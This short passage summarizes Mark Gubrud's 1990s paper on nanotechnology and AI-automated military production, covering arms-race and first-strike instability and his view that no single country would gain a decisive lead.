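Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper from the 1990s, treats nanotechnology and military production fully automated by AI as similar dangers. If two roughly equal rivals could both multiply their arsenals quickly, each would feel pressure to start first, and once their forces were in close contact, whoever struck first would have the advantage. Conventional factories would create the same pressure, but over years instead of weeks, leaving more time for negotiation. Gubrud doubted that even nanotechnology would give one country a decisive lead. He expected several countries to develop it at about the same time, and thought politicians would probably not dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal.
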